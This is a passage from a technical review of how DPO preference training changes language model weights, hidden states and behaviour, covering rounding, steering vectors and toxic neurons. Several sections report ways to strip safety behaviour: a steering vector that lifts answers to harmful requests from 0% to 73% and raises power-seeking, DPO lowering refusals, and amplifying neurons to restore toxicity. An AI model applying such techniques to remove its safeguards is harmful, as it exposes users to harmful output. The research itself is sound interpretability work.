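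The same limit applies to the layers, where small changes can add up to a large effect. Suppose one output of a matrix is the sum of 4,096 inputs of size 1, each multiplied by a weight of size 0.02, with unrelated signs. The output is typically about 1.3 in size. If every weight moves by 0.0005 in the direction that matches its input's sign, the output changes by 2.0. If each weight moves by a tenth of that, which is 0.25% of its size, the output still changes by 0.2, or about 16%. Gradient descent tends to align the changes this way because each weight's gradient contains its input as a factor.

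A lookup in the input table selects one row and sums nothing, so a 2.5% change in that row changes the first layer's input by 2.5%. Later layers may amplify the difference, but the lookup does not. This is the best reason to regard the input table as the wrong place to look, but it does not apply to the output table. A token's logit is a sum over all the entries of the hidden state, so small aligned changes to an unembedding vector can add up just as they do in a layer.

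### How many weights change

If low learning rates explain why the embeddings are stable, the other weights should also have moved very little. At first sight, the evidence from Mukherjee and colleagues even suggests that most weights take no part in DPO. They found high overall update sparsity in the Tulu 3 models (81.4% at 8 billion parameters and 95.2% at 70 billion), and similar sparsity in every layer and almost every type of matrix. The exception was the normalization weights, which hardly ever changed.

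They then tested whether the changed weights are enough by themselves. After an ordinary DPO run, they went back to the starting model and trained it again on the same data, this time freezing every weight that had ended the first run unchanged. The restricted run averaged 41.9% on five sets of test questions, slightly better than the first run's 40.3%. Its weights also ended close to those of the first run, with 94.0% agreeing to within 0.00001 and all of them to within 0.0001.

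This agreement is less remarkable given that the published Tulu 3 8B models from before and after DPO already agree in 81.4% of their weights. The test also required a complete first run to find out which weights to train. It shows that training the selected weights is sufficient, but not why the others stayed the same.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training data that the policy already finds likely, since such data should require little change. Their main counterexample to sparsity is Zephyr-7b-beta, whose DPO data were far from its policy. Only 6.8% of its weights were unchanged according to the paper's text, or 7.7% according to its table. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about 90% of its weights unchanged after SFT on its own selected responses, so sparse updates are not specific to preference training or reinforcement learning. But Zephyr is a published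 model that may differ from Tulu in other ways, such as the length of training, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of the data.

### What rounding hides

Low numerical precision is a simpler explanation. Developers usually store and run language models in bfloat16, a number format with only eight significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Near 0.02, the gap is about 0.00012. A weight that starts on one of these values must move half that distance before it rounds to the next, which takes 122 full steps in the same direction at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. A weight above 0.25 would have to move 0.00098, almost twice the practical limit for the whole run. Normalization weights usually start at 1 before pretraining, so this may be why they appear never to change.

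Miahi and Belilovsky measured the effect in GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, on five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each step, about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. A change to a weight $w$ smaller than roughly $|w|/256$ disappears when the software rounds the weight for the next pass through the network. Many training systems also keep a more precise float32 copy, where small changes can accumulate until they alter the rounded value. Without that copy, the small changes are permanently lost. These experiments used a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, six times the peak in the DPO example, so rounding should hide even more of the changes DPO makes to the weights.

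Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, reach a similar diagnosis for reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They object that Mukherjee and colleagues used a fixed tolerance of 0.00001, which is unreliable when the gaps between stored values depend on the size of the weight. In an appendix, Mukherjee and colleagues repeat their count with a tolerance a thousand times stricter, and the sparsity falls from 81.4% to 76.0% in the smaller Tulu model and from 95.2% to 87.6% in the larger one. By the stricter count, DPO altered about 12% of the larger model's stored weights, not 5%. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared.

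The most direct evidence about DPO comes from *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026). Altaf trained two small models with several methods, including DPO on Qwen2.5-0.5B. In the first runs, which stored weights in bfloat16, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. Altaf discarded those results as an artefact and repeated the work with float32 weights. In each of the float32 runs, including those with DPO, at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed unchanged. The published measurements leave out both embedding tables, but they show that DPO does not inherently change only a small part of the layers.

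The claim that DPO trains only a small subnetwork is therefore wrong as originally stated. DPO changes nearly all the weights it is free to train, but most of the changes are too small to register in bfloat16. The sparsity is still real for users who run the model in bfloat16, because the model then computes with the rounded values. Rounding also explains why the restricted retraining worked. A change that rounding removes cannot affect the model's output, so blocking it should do little harm. The contrast with SFT partly reflects the learning rate, since Lu and colleagues used $2\times10^{-5}$ for SFT, 40 times their rate for DPO.

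The visible changes also tend to occur in the same weights across runs. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO twice with different random seeds, about 60.5% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, against 36.7% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement-learning runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, and also found more overlap than expected by chance. They conclude that the pretrained model biases updates towards particular regions. But both chance figures treat all weights alike, whereas small weights cross a rounding boundary more easily in any run. This alone would produce some overlap, so a fairer baseline would compare weights of similar size.

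### What the rank of an update shows

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the sparse DPO updates have almost full rank. An update can be both sparse and full-rank. For example, changing only the diagonal of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns alters one weight in 4,096, but the update has full rank.

Rank counts a very weak direction the same as a strong one, so full rank cannot show that DPO spreads its effect evenly over thousands of directions. Altaf therefore compared each update with a random matrix of the same shape. In the DPO update to Qwen2.5-0.5B, 96.6% of the possible directions were at least 1% as strong as the strongest one, compared with 99.6% for random noise. By this count, the update looks almost random.

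Stable rank gives a different result. It divides the total squared strength of all directions by the squared strength of the strongest, so it is low when a few directions dominate. For the DPO update it was 5.3% of the maximum, against 43.6% for noise. The strongest direction held 5.8% of the update's total squared size, about ten times the share of the strongest direction in noise. The update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. It is unclear from these figures how this fits with reports that hidden states shift in nearly a single direction.

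Rounding in published models adds a small amount of noise, which has nearly full rank. Altaf warns that rounding may account for many of the directions counted this way in the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B, a released bfloat16 model. The Tulu models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined are also in bfloat16, so some of their 99.8% could come from rounding.

The shape of the update is not specific to learning preferences either. Altaf trained another copy after swapping the preferred and dispreferred responses in a random half of the pairs, which leaves no consistent preference to learn. The stable rank was 5.5%, almost the same as with correct labels. Comparing the updates with their signs included did distinguish the two models, so the content of the training lies in the particular directions rather than their number.

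Ruscio and Thompson studied the matrices that attention uses to decide which earlier positions to draw on, measuring how much of the update to them fell within the 50 directions in which the input varies most. For the change from SFT to DPO, the share was 2.08 times chance in Tulu 3 8B and 2.67 times chance in OLMo 2 7B. When hidden states have 4,096 entries, twice chance is still only about 2.4% of the update. Across 14 comparisons of pretrained models with their post-trained versions, they also examined the matrices that write a layer's results back into the hidden state. The share of the update within the 50 directions to which the unembedding table responds most strongly was barely above chance (1.10 times).

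The changes in the layers are therefore not concentrated on the directions with the strongest immediate effect on the logits. In a controlled experiment on Pythia-410M, SFT and DPO produced very similar patterns, with 3.52 and 3.74 times the share expected by chance in the attention matrices, respectively. Ruscio and Thompson attribute this similarity to the factor $a_t$ in the gradient. They argue that the inputs to a matrix are the same whatever the loss, so different training objectives tend to change it in similar directions.

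### Small weight changes and large changes in behaviour

Lu and colleagues measured weights, hidden states and behaviour in the same models. They took an early version of OLMo-2-1B and continued its pretraining for 500 million tokens, using ordinary web text for one copy and text about safety for another. Both copies then went through identical SFT and DPO. By the end of DPO, the weights in each layer had changed by about 0.17% of their overall size. Nearly all of that change had happened by step 200. For a weight of 0.02, this average is a change of 0.000034, about half of what it takes to change the stored bfloat16 value.

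The hidden states changed much more. Their cosine distance from the SFT model, averaged over layers, was between 0.016 and 0.022, depending on the model and the type of prompt. That is a rotation of 10 to 12 degrees, which moves the vector sideways by about a fifth of its length, roughly a hundred times the relative change in the weights. The weight and hidden-state figures come from a single training run per model, but the gap between them is too large to be due to chance. Small changes in many weights add up within a layer and then across layers, as in the example with 4,096 inputs.

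DPO also changed behaviour sharply, cutting the web-text model's refusal rate on three sets of harmful requests by 32.2 percentage points, averaged over three runs. The preference data rewarded helpfulness and did not target refusals, so this was a side effect. The safety-text model's refusal rate fell by only 24.0 points, although the average change in its weights was the same to within a tenth of a percent. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to its effect. Two updates of equal size can differ in direction, and the same update can act differently on models with different training histories.

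### Whether the tables move, and whether they need to

This evidence makes it likely that the embedding tables change little during DPO, but it is indirect. No published measurement of both tables before and after DPO has been found. The sparsity of the whole model can't replace that measurement, because the tables are a small part of the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the base of the smaller Tulu model, the two tables hold about 1.05 billion of the 8 billion parameters, so even if neither had changed, they would account for only 13 of the 81.4 percentage points of sparsity.

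The closest available measurement is for reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared published models with 7 billion parameters layer by layer and found few updates to either the input or the output embedding table after reinforcement learning. SFT also left the input table almost unchanged, but it changed the output table considerably. If the input table barely changes even when SFT alters most other weights, its stability after DPO would need no explanation specific to preference training. But the comparison used bfloat16 weights and the same tolerance of 0.00001, so it would have missed small changes.

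Pretraining shows a similar difference between the input and output tables. Lopardo and colleagues trained a version of OLMo-1B with separate tables and found that, after the first 20,000 steps, the average cosine similarity to the starting values was 0.87 for the input table and 0.56 for the output table. These numbers do not carry over to DPO, because pretraining uses much higher learning rates and starts from random values. Still, the difference suggests that claims about "the embeddings" should report the two tables separately.

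The published Tulu 3 8B models from before and after DPO would allow such a comparison, since Llama 3 models have separate input and output tables. The most informative analysis would relate each row's movement to how often its token occurs in the training pairs. Rounding has already removed small changes from the published files, so a new DPO run with float32 weights would give a better answer.

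Another approach is to freeze the embedding tables and see whether DPO still works. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, inserted a new layer between the input table and the first original layer. The layer initially passed its input on unchanged, so the model behaved exactly as before. They then used DPO to train only this layer, which held about 2% of the parameters in Llama 3.1 8B.

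The results were close to those of full DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with those of a reference system, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 3.1% to 20.5%, compared with 20.2% for full DPO. On Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder prompts, full DPO scored slightly higher, 26.2% to 24.4%. The method did worse in longer conversations. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score for the second turn of a dialogue fell from 7.01 to 6.70, whereas full DPO raised it to 7.80. The researchers attribute the drop to preference data that contain only single-turn dialogues, but full DPO improved the score with the same data, so the restriction to one layer probably contributed.

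The experiment shows that DPO can produce most of its usual gains without any change to the stored tables. The input side of the model may still matter, because the trained layer acts directly on the token embeddings and passes altered vectors to everything above it. In a further test on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained only one of the original layers. Training the first layer, which changes what the model computes from the fixed embeddings, gave a win rate of 14.9% on AlpacaEval 2. Training the last layer gave 4.0%, barely above the SFT model's 3.1%.

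## The view that DPO adds one direction to the hidden states

If both embedding tables stay fixed, DPO can change a model's output only by changing its hidden states. Raina and colleagues argue that it does so by moving the hidden state of every prompt in nearly the same direction. Training would then have almost the same effect as adding a steering vector, and subtracting that vector would undo the effect.

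### The argument

The argument starts from the fact that the log-odds between two tokens after the same text equal $h\cdot(u_w-u_l)$. Raina and colleagues call the difference $v=u_w-u_l$ the preference vector. With the output table frozen, $v$ is constant, so training can increase the log-odds only by moving $h$ further along $v$, which is also the direction in which the gradient pushes it. Movement at right angles to $v$ would not change the log-odds, so it would not reduce the loss.

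They then generalize from one pair to all prompts. The push, they argue, has approximately the same direction everywhere, which gives

$$h_{\text{DPO}}(x)\approx h_0(x)+\alpha v$$

where $h_0$ is the hidden state before training and $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. If all hidden states move by the same vector, the difference between any two of them stays exactly the same. This would explain how a model could behave differently while its concepts keep their places relative to one another.

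Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO "teaches models what to say, not what to believe". They also point out that a single direction can carry only one adjustment, so separate goals such as safety and creativity would each need their own vector or a different kind of training.

### The experiments

Raina and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B using DPO with $\beta=1$ on two preference datasets, OASST1 and Anthropic HH. OASST1 consists of assistant conversations written and rated by volunteers, and Anthropic HH contains human comparisons of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. For a set of held-out prompts, they measured how DPO changed the final-layer hidden states and averaged these changes to get the mean shift, $v^\star$. Most individual shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with $v^\star$, or an angle of 16 to 23 degrees.

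They also collected the individual shifts in a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how strong the shifts are along each independent direction. The second-largest value was typically less than a tenth of the largest. A single direction dominated most clearly in layers 22 to 30 of 32, where the hidden states also became less varied than in the original model. They report the same pattern in a second model, listed as Mistral-1.3B.

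Two further experiments changed the hidden states. In the interpolation test, the researchers added a multiple of the preference vector to the original model's hidden states. As the multiple grew, a language-model judge gave the responses higher alignment scores, and their toxicity fell. Beyond a moderate multiple, the responses drifted away from the reference texts. In the inversion test, the researchers subtracted a multiple of an averaged vector from the DPO model's hidden states. Its alignment scores fell steadily, and at a multiple of about 1 it behaved almost like the original model.

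### Where the identity breaks

The equation for the log-odds is exact when each response is a single token following the same text. But responses in these datasets usually have many tokens. A model has unembedding vectors only for individual tokens, so the equation fails even for two-token responses.

Suppose a user asks whether the bank is open, and the preferred answer is "Closed today" while the dispreferred one is "Open today". The gap between their log-probabilities is

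$$h\cdot(u_{\text{Closed}}-u_{\text{Open}})+\log P(\text{today}\mid\text{Closed})-\log P(\text{today}\mid\text{Open})$$

Only the first term has the form of the identity. The model computes the other two from different hidden states, one after "Closed" and one after "Open", and each has its own softmax denominator, so they don't reduce to the product of one hidden state and one fixed vector.

If the model gives "Closed" a probability of 30% and "Open" 60%, the first term is −0.69, so the preferred answer appears less likely. But if "today" has a probability of 50% after "Closed" and 20% after "Open", the complete answers have probabilities of 15% and 12%. The true gap is +0.22, so the preferred answer is actually more likely.

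The directions differ too. Both answers end in "today", so the preference vector for the second position would be $u_{\text{today}}-u_{\text{today}}=0$, which implies no push at all. The actual gradient depends on the alternatives the model considers likely:

| Hidden state | Probabilities of the next token | Direction in which DPO pushes it |
|---|---|---|
| After the question | "Closed" 30%, "Open" 60% | $u_{\text{Closed}}-u_{\text{Open}}$ |
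| After "Closed" | "today" 50%, "now" 40%, full stop 10% | $0.5\,u_{\text{today}}-0.4\,u_{\text{now}}-0.1\,u_{\text{stop}}$ |
| After "Open" | "today" 20%, "until" 70%, "now" 10% | $-0.8\,u_{\text{today}}+0.7\,u_{\text{until}}+0.1\,u_{\text{now}}$ |

A single pair of two-word answers thus pushes three hidden states in three directions, and the pushes after "Closed" and "Open" partly oppose each other. *MetaSteer* states the same limit more generally, noting that in longer responses the identity is exact only at the position where the two responses first differ.

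That position can matter a great deal, because a reply to a harmful request usually continues as a refusal if it begins with "Sorry" and usually doesn't if it begins with "Sure". The identity may be a reasonable approximation for behaviour that depends on one early choice, but it is a poor one for qualities that depend on choices throughout the text, such as the accuracy of a long summary.

### From many preference vectors to one shift

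Even at the point of divergence, the preference vector depends on the two tokens being compared. It is $u_{\text{Closed}}-u_{\text{Open}}$ for a question about Sunday and the negative of that for a question about Monday, when the bank is open. A third pair might contrast "Sorry" with "Sure", which would give a different vector.

Raina and colleagues partly recognize this. They write that the combined update lies in the space spanned by all the preference vectors, and that it has low rank if these vectors cluster around a few attributes such as helpfulness and honesty. But they report no measurement of how closely the vectors cluster.

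One of the paper's figures plots the gradient at a grid of points around one hidden state, and all the arrows are parallel. They had to be, because for a fixed pair of tokens the gradient is parallel to $v$ at every point. The figure illustrates this identity, but it doesn't show that the direction is universal, because it doesn't test other pairs.

The mean shift is the average difference between two models' hidden states, whereas the preference vector comes from one model's output table. The paper's conclusion nevertheless equates the two, writing $v^\star=u_w-u_l$ in its own notation.

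This does not follow from the gradient, because an optimizer changes weights and not hidden states. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $h$ with respect to the weights. If the loss pushes $h$ along $v$, one small step of plain gradient descent changes the hidden state by approximately

$$\Delta h\approx c\,JJ^{\top}v$$

where $c$ is a positive number. The matrix $JJ^{\top}$ generally turns $v$ in another direction. Adam turns it further by rescaling each weight's step, and every other training pair adds its own contribution. Whether the mean shift ends up parallel to a preference vector is therefore something to measure. Raina and colleagues compare the mean shift with the individual shifts and with the strongest singular direction, but they report no cosine between it and the preference vectors.

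The gap also affects the two interventions. The interpolation test adds the preference vector of a token pair. The inversion test subtracts a vector described in the text as the dataset average of the preference vectors, but the paper uses the same symbol for the mean shift. The tests therefore do not clearly show that the same vector can both produce and remove the effect of DPO.

A fixed vector at the final layer would also have a very limited effect. If $\lambda v$ is added to the hidden state after the last normalization step, the logit of token $t$ becomes

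$$h\cdot u_t+\lambda\,v\cdot u_t$$

The second term is the same in every context, so it gives each token a constant bonus or penalty. These adjustments could make a model more polite or more likely to refuse, but they could not teach it to answer "Closed" on Sundays and "Open" on Mondays, because they would favour the same word on both days.

Raina and colleagues allow the size of the shift to vary with the prompt, but this helps only if the shift reverses direction for some prompts. The reported cosines are nearly all close to +1, so such reversals appear to be rare. A vector added in an earlier layer is less restricted, because later layers can process it differently depending on the context.

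### What the design fixes in advance

Raina and colleagues froze both tables, so the embeddings could not change and the whole effect had to pass through the hidden states. If the subtracted vector is the mean shift, the inversion test also largely repeats the cosine result. Subtracting the average difference between two models will bring the hidden states of one close to those of the other when the individual differences are similar. With shifts of equal length and a cosine of 0.94, about a third of the original distance remains. Both models use the same output table, so similar final hidden states also give similar predictions.

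The most important omission is a comparison with SFT. The experiment starts from the pretrained Llama-2-7B, and the paper describes no SFT stage before DPO. The model therefore has to learn to respond as an assistant, which could move every prompt's hidden state in a common direction whatever the preferences are. High cosines don't show how much of the shift comes from the preferences themselves. The researchers could have trained a second copy to imitate only the preferred responses, or run DPO with randomly swapped labels, as Altaf did when studying the weights.

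The paper also gives too little detail to judge how reliable the numbers are. It has no results tables and does not report how many prompts the cosines and singular values come from, or whether the researchers repeated the training. It lists a truthfulness benchmark among its measures but gives no scores for it.

The experiment used $\beta=1$. At that value, a pair stops affecting the policy after a much smaller change than at the more common 0.1, so the model may have changed much less than a typical DPO model. Linear approximations work best for small changes, so the same measurements at $\beta=0.1$ might show a less uniform shift.

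None of the reported measurements tests what the model believes, in any sense. A uniform shift would preserve the arrangement of the hidden states, but that wouldn't show that the model's beliefs are unchanged. A more relevant test would check whether the model's answers stay consistent when someone rephrases a question or asks about the consequences of an answer. Raina and colleagues recommend this kind of consistency as a goal for future training methods but don't measure it in their own models. The experiments also don't test how long the new behaviour lasts under further training.

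### The works cited for reversal

Raina and colleagues cite two earlier works to support the claim that subtracting a vector reverses preference training. The preprint number their reference list gives for each work leads to a paper on a different subject.

The first entry describes a 2025 paper on the reversibility of preference tuning, but its number belongs to *Layer by Layer* (Zhao, Ziser and Cohen, 2024). That study is about instruction tuning, a form of SFT, and doesn't examine DPO or how to reverse it. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on more than 60 language tasks and examined which layers came to store task-specific information. From about layer 10 onwards, it took more dimensions to account for 99% of the variance in the tuned model's hidden states than in the original model's, whereas Raina and colleagues report a loss of variety in the upper layers after DPO. The training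 was different, so the two results don't contradict each other, but *Layer by Layer* does show that fine-tuning the same base model doesn't always compress its hidden states.

The second entry describes a 2023 paper on "additive patch tuning", but its number leads to *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* by Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), which is about processing very long texts with limited memory. They found that models pay a surprising amount of attention to the first few tokens, and keeping those tokens in memory prevents performance from collapsing. This finding has no bearing on whether preference training can be reversed.

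The references as given do not support the claim, though papers matching the cited titles may exist elsewhere. The paper's only remaining evidence for reversal is the inversion test.

### Moving hidden states from a tuned model to its base model

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, reached a similar conclusion by activation patching. The study used the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, and 80 response pairs from Anthropic's preference data. For each pair, Chaudhury measured how strongly the base model favoured the preferred response, replaced the hidden states in one layer with those of the Instruct model on the same text, and measured again.

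Patching the Instruct model's hidden states into the base model's middle layers increased the preference for the better response, while patching the early or late layers had little effect. Patching from the base model into the Instruct model changed little. Random noise also had almost no effect, which suggests that the result depends on the content of the Instruct model's hidden states and not just on the disturbance.

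Chaudhury also used LASSO regression to predict the size of the effect from the distance between the two models' hidden states in each layer. LASSO sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero, and only layer 8 kept a nonzero coefficient. That coefficient was −0.18, so a larger distance in that layer went with a smaller gain. This makes it doubtful that distance measures how much the layer contributes to alignment.

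Chaudhury kept only the four strongest components of the Instruct model's hidden states in layer 9. Patching in this reduced version had an average effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full hidden states. This suggests that a coarse copy of the states is enough to produce the measured effect. It does not show that tuning moved the states in only four directions, because the components came from the hidden states themselves, not from the difference between the two models.

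The numbers are also hard to interpret. An effect of 160 in log-probability multiplies the odds between two responses by about $10^{69}$, far more than one would expect from an ordinary change in preferences. The four components hold about 15% of the variance according to the text, but the table gives a variance ratio of 0.986.

The study also does not isolate DPO. Its text says that the Instruct model went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but a figure label refers to DPO. La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering*, list the same model as trained with SFT and RLHF. The comparison therefore covers all of Meta's post-training, in a single model family.

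The location also differs from the one in the Llama-2 experiment. Layers 8 and 9 are in the middle of a 16-layer model, while layers 22 to 30 are in the upper part of a 32-layer model. The two findings therefore do not confirm each other on where DPO acts, but they could still be compatible, since a change made in the middle layers might become more uniform as later layers process it.

### Training a single vector with a DPO-like loss

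A more direct test is to let preference training change only one vector. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, did this with a method called BiPO. They froze all the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat and trained a vector of 4,096 values, which they added to the hidden state at every token position in layer 15. They used the DPO loss with $\beta=0.1$ and took the same model without the vector as the reference model.

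At each training step, BiPO randomly adds or subtracts the vector. When it subtracts, it also swaps the preferred and dispreferred responses. This trains the vector and its negative to have opposite effects, so users can adjust the strength and direction of the behaviour after training.

This small intervention had large effects. GPT-4 rated the model's answers for power-seeking on a scale from 1 to 4. Adding the vector raised the average rating from 1.67 to 2.38, and subtracting it lowered the average to 1.20. Another vector raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 0% to 73%. The vectors for four personas, including power-seeking, changed accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by no more than half a percentage point.

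Cao and colleagues also tried vectors computed by averaging the differences between hidden states for contrasting answers. On the same harmful requests, two such vectors left the share of answers at 0%, so the average difference between hidden states is not always a direction that changes the behaviour. This matters for the mean shift, which is also an average difference, though between two models rather than two answers.

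A comparison with DPO covered only power-seeking. The vector produced a wider range of behaviour than DPO applied through LoRA, which trains small added matrices while the original weights stay frozen. But the LoRA version trained for two passes through the data and the vector for twenty, so this test does not show that a vector matches or exceeds fully trained DPO.

BiPO did much worse in an independent test by Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. They trained vectors to make Gemma-2 models work a given concept into their answers while following the user's instructions. On a scale from 0 to 2, BiPO vectors scored 0.17 to 0.22. Vectors of the same kind trained with a new preference loss, which uses no reference model, scored 0.61 to 0.89.

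The poor scores therefore come more from how BiPO trains the vector than from the limits of a single vector. Wu and colleagues suspect that comparison with the reference model makes BiPO less effective when the desired response is very unlikely, such as an answer about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. However, their task favours steering, because each vector has to add only one theme.

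*Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared BiPO with published DPO models on two broader tasks. In the first, the model had to answer from a supplied text even when the text conflicted with what the model had already learned, and the score is how often the required answer appeared. In the second, the model had to summarize Reddit posts, and the score is how often a judge preferred its summary to one written by a person.

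| Task and model | SFT | BiPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from a text, Llama-3-8B | 59.4% | 82.0% | 88.9% |
| Answers from a text, Qwen2-7B | 39.3% | 84.9% | 79.3% |
| Summaries, GPT-J-6B | 44.4% | 51.9% | 62.1% |
| Summaries, LION-Llama-3-8B | 71.4% | 78.0% | 84.7% |

On the first task, one vector produced about three quarters of DPO's improvement in Llama-3-8B and exceeded DPO's improvement in Qwen2-7B. On summaries, it produced 42% of DPO's improvement in Llama-3-8B and 50% in Qwen2-7B. This fits the idea that a single direction can represent a general instruction such as "use the supplied text" better than it can represent the many choices a good summary requires. But the methods used different training data and amounts of computation, so part of the gap may come from that.

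Making the added vector depend on the hidden state did not reliably close the gap. LoReFT, which does this, scored below BiPO on summaries for both models. Zhang and colleagues' method also makes its changes depend on the hidden state, but applies them at a few selected attention heads. It reached 61.7% on GPT-J-6B, nearly the same as DPO. Where to intervene and how to train the intervention may therefore matter as much as whether the vector is fixed.

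### Finding a vector without training

La Cava and Tagarelli's method, PALRS, obtains a steering vector from preference pairs without any optimization. It passes 100 preferred and 100 dispreferred answers through a model, averages each group's hidden states at a chosen layer and position, and subtracts one average from the other. It then rescales the difference and adds it to the hidden states in one layer while the model generates text.

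The tests covered five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on reduced versions of two benchmarks, GSM8K for school mathematics and HumanEval for programming. Vectors from mathematical preference pairs improved every model's GSM8K score. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rose from 0.72 to 0.82. Vectors from programming pairs raised every model's HumanEval score by between 3% and 53% of its starting value, with the largest relative gain in Mistral 7B, which rose from 0.15 to 0.23. These figures come from the best configuration found for each model, so they probably somewhat overstate how well the method would work on new problems. At the highest strength tested, all models showed signs of too much steering.

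PALRS also outperformed DPO on both benchmarks, but the researchers trained DPO on the same 100 pairs, which is very little data for a method that adjusts millions or billions of weights. All five models had already gone through SFT, and four had also gone through some form of reinforcement learning. The results therefore show that hidden states in such models already contain a usable difference between better and worse answers, but not that DPO created this difference or that it works the same way as PALRS.

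La Cava and Tagarelli also argue that the difference has a consistent direction across pairs, because the hidden states of preferred and dispreferred answers are separated by small angles. But small angles within pairs don't show this, because the differences could still point in different directions from one pair to another. The steering results are better evidence for a shared direction, since an average of unrelated differences would probably have little useful effect.

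BiPO and PALRS show that adding one vector can change behaviour substantially, but neither study compares its vector with the shift in hidden states that ordinary DPO produces. A direct test would train a BiPO vector and a full DPO model on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT model, and measure the angle between the vector and the DPO shift at the same layer. Removing the component along the BiPO vector from the DPO model's hidden states would show how much of the model's behaviour depends on that direction.

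## The view that DPO makes many small changes across the network

A uniform shift in the hidden states must still come from somewhere in the layers. Studies of how DPO reduces toxic language attribute the reduction to small changes in very many neurons. Many of these changes cancel out, and a slight imbalance among the rest may be enough to change what the model writes.

### How a layer writes to the hidden state

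Researchers usually call the feed-forward network in each layer an MLP, short for multilayer perceptron. It adds its output to the hidden state, and this output is a weighted sum of stored vectors:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,v_i,\qquad g_i=\varphi(k_i\cdot x)$$

Each term belongs to one neuron, which has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The dot product of the key vector with the incoming hidden state $x$ measures how well the text so far matches the neuron's pattern. The function $\varphi$ turns this dot product into an activation $g_i$, which determines how much of the value vector the neuron adds. After training, the value vectors are fixed, and only the activations vary with the text.

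Llama, Gemma and Mistral models compute each neuron's activation as a product of two factors, one of which acts as a gate that can shut the neuron off. The output is still a weighted sum of value vectors. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, about 98,000 in total, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000.

A neuron changes the logit of token $t$ by $g_i\,(v_i\cdot u_t)$, ignoring later layers and the final normalization. If its value vector $v_i$ points towards the unembedding vectors $u_t$ of swear words, the neuron makes swearing more likely whenever its activation $g_i$ is positive. DPO could prevent this by changing the value vector or by keeping the activation low.

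### Toxic vectors that stay in place

The first detailed study, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), examined GPT-2 Medium and Llama-2-7B and found that DPO keeps the activation low. The researchers first trained a linear probe, a single vector whose dot product with a hidden state indicates how likely a text is to be toxic. They trained it on 561,808 labelled online comments, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly.

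They then picked the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe. Many of them promoted swear words or insults. Subtracting one of these vectors from GPT-2's final hidden states lowered the average toxicity of its output from 0.453 to 0.305, on a scale from 0 to 1.

For DPO, the researchers created 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuations normally. For the dispreferred ones, a technique called PPLM used the probe to push the model's hidden states towards toxicity during generation. The two continuations in a pair therefore differ along the direction the researchers later used to study the trained model, which may make the effect of DPO look simpler than it would with pairs written by people.

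DPO lowered GPT-2's toxicity to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text. Every set of weights, including the toxic value vectors and the token embeddings, still had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. This partly fills the gap in direct evidence about the embedding tables, but it gives only a lower limit on similarity and no figures for individual rows.

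GPT-2's unembedding table changed most, with a difference in norm of up to 0.001, compared with an average below 0.00001 elsewhere. This is odd because the standard GPT-2 uses one table for both input and output. The training software may have kept two copies, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Although the toxic value vectors stayed in place, their activations fell. In GPT-2, DPO moved the hidden states entering the later MLPs in a consistent direction, away from the region where the toxic neurons become active. Lee and colleagues traced this shift to the value vectors of earlier layers, most of which had moved in the opposite direction. The directions are opposite because inactive neurons in GPT-2 have slightly negative activations, which reverse the direction of the value vectors they multiply.

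Suppose, with invented numbers, that DPO moves a neuron's value vector by 0.001 against the direction of the shift, and that the neuron's activation is −0.1. Its contribution to the hidden state then changes by 0.0001 along the shift. If all 4,096 neurons in a layer did the same, the total would be 0.41, and over 18 layers it would be 7.4, even though no single neuron had changed noticeably.

In Llama-2, by contrast, both factors of the activation became smaller for the toxic neurons, which largely switched those neurons off.

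Multiplying just seven toxic key vectors in the DPO-trained GPT-2 by 10 raised its toxicity back to about the original level, at 0.458, with no loss of fluency. In Llama-2, DPO had lowered toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138. Forcing eight gates open raised it to 0.217, and tripling the other factor raised it to 0.244, so each change restored between a third and a half of the toxicity DPO had removed.

These results show that the toxic vectors can still produce toxic text, but not that DPO reduced toxicity by making them less active, since amplifying a few neurons tenfold could overwhelm many other changes.

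### How much the toxic neurons explain

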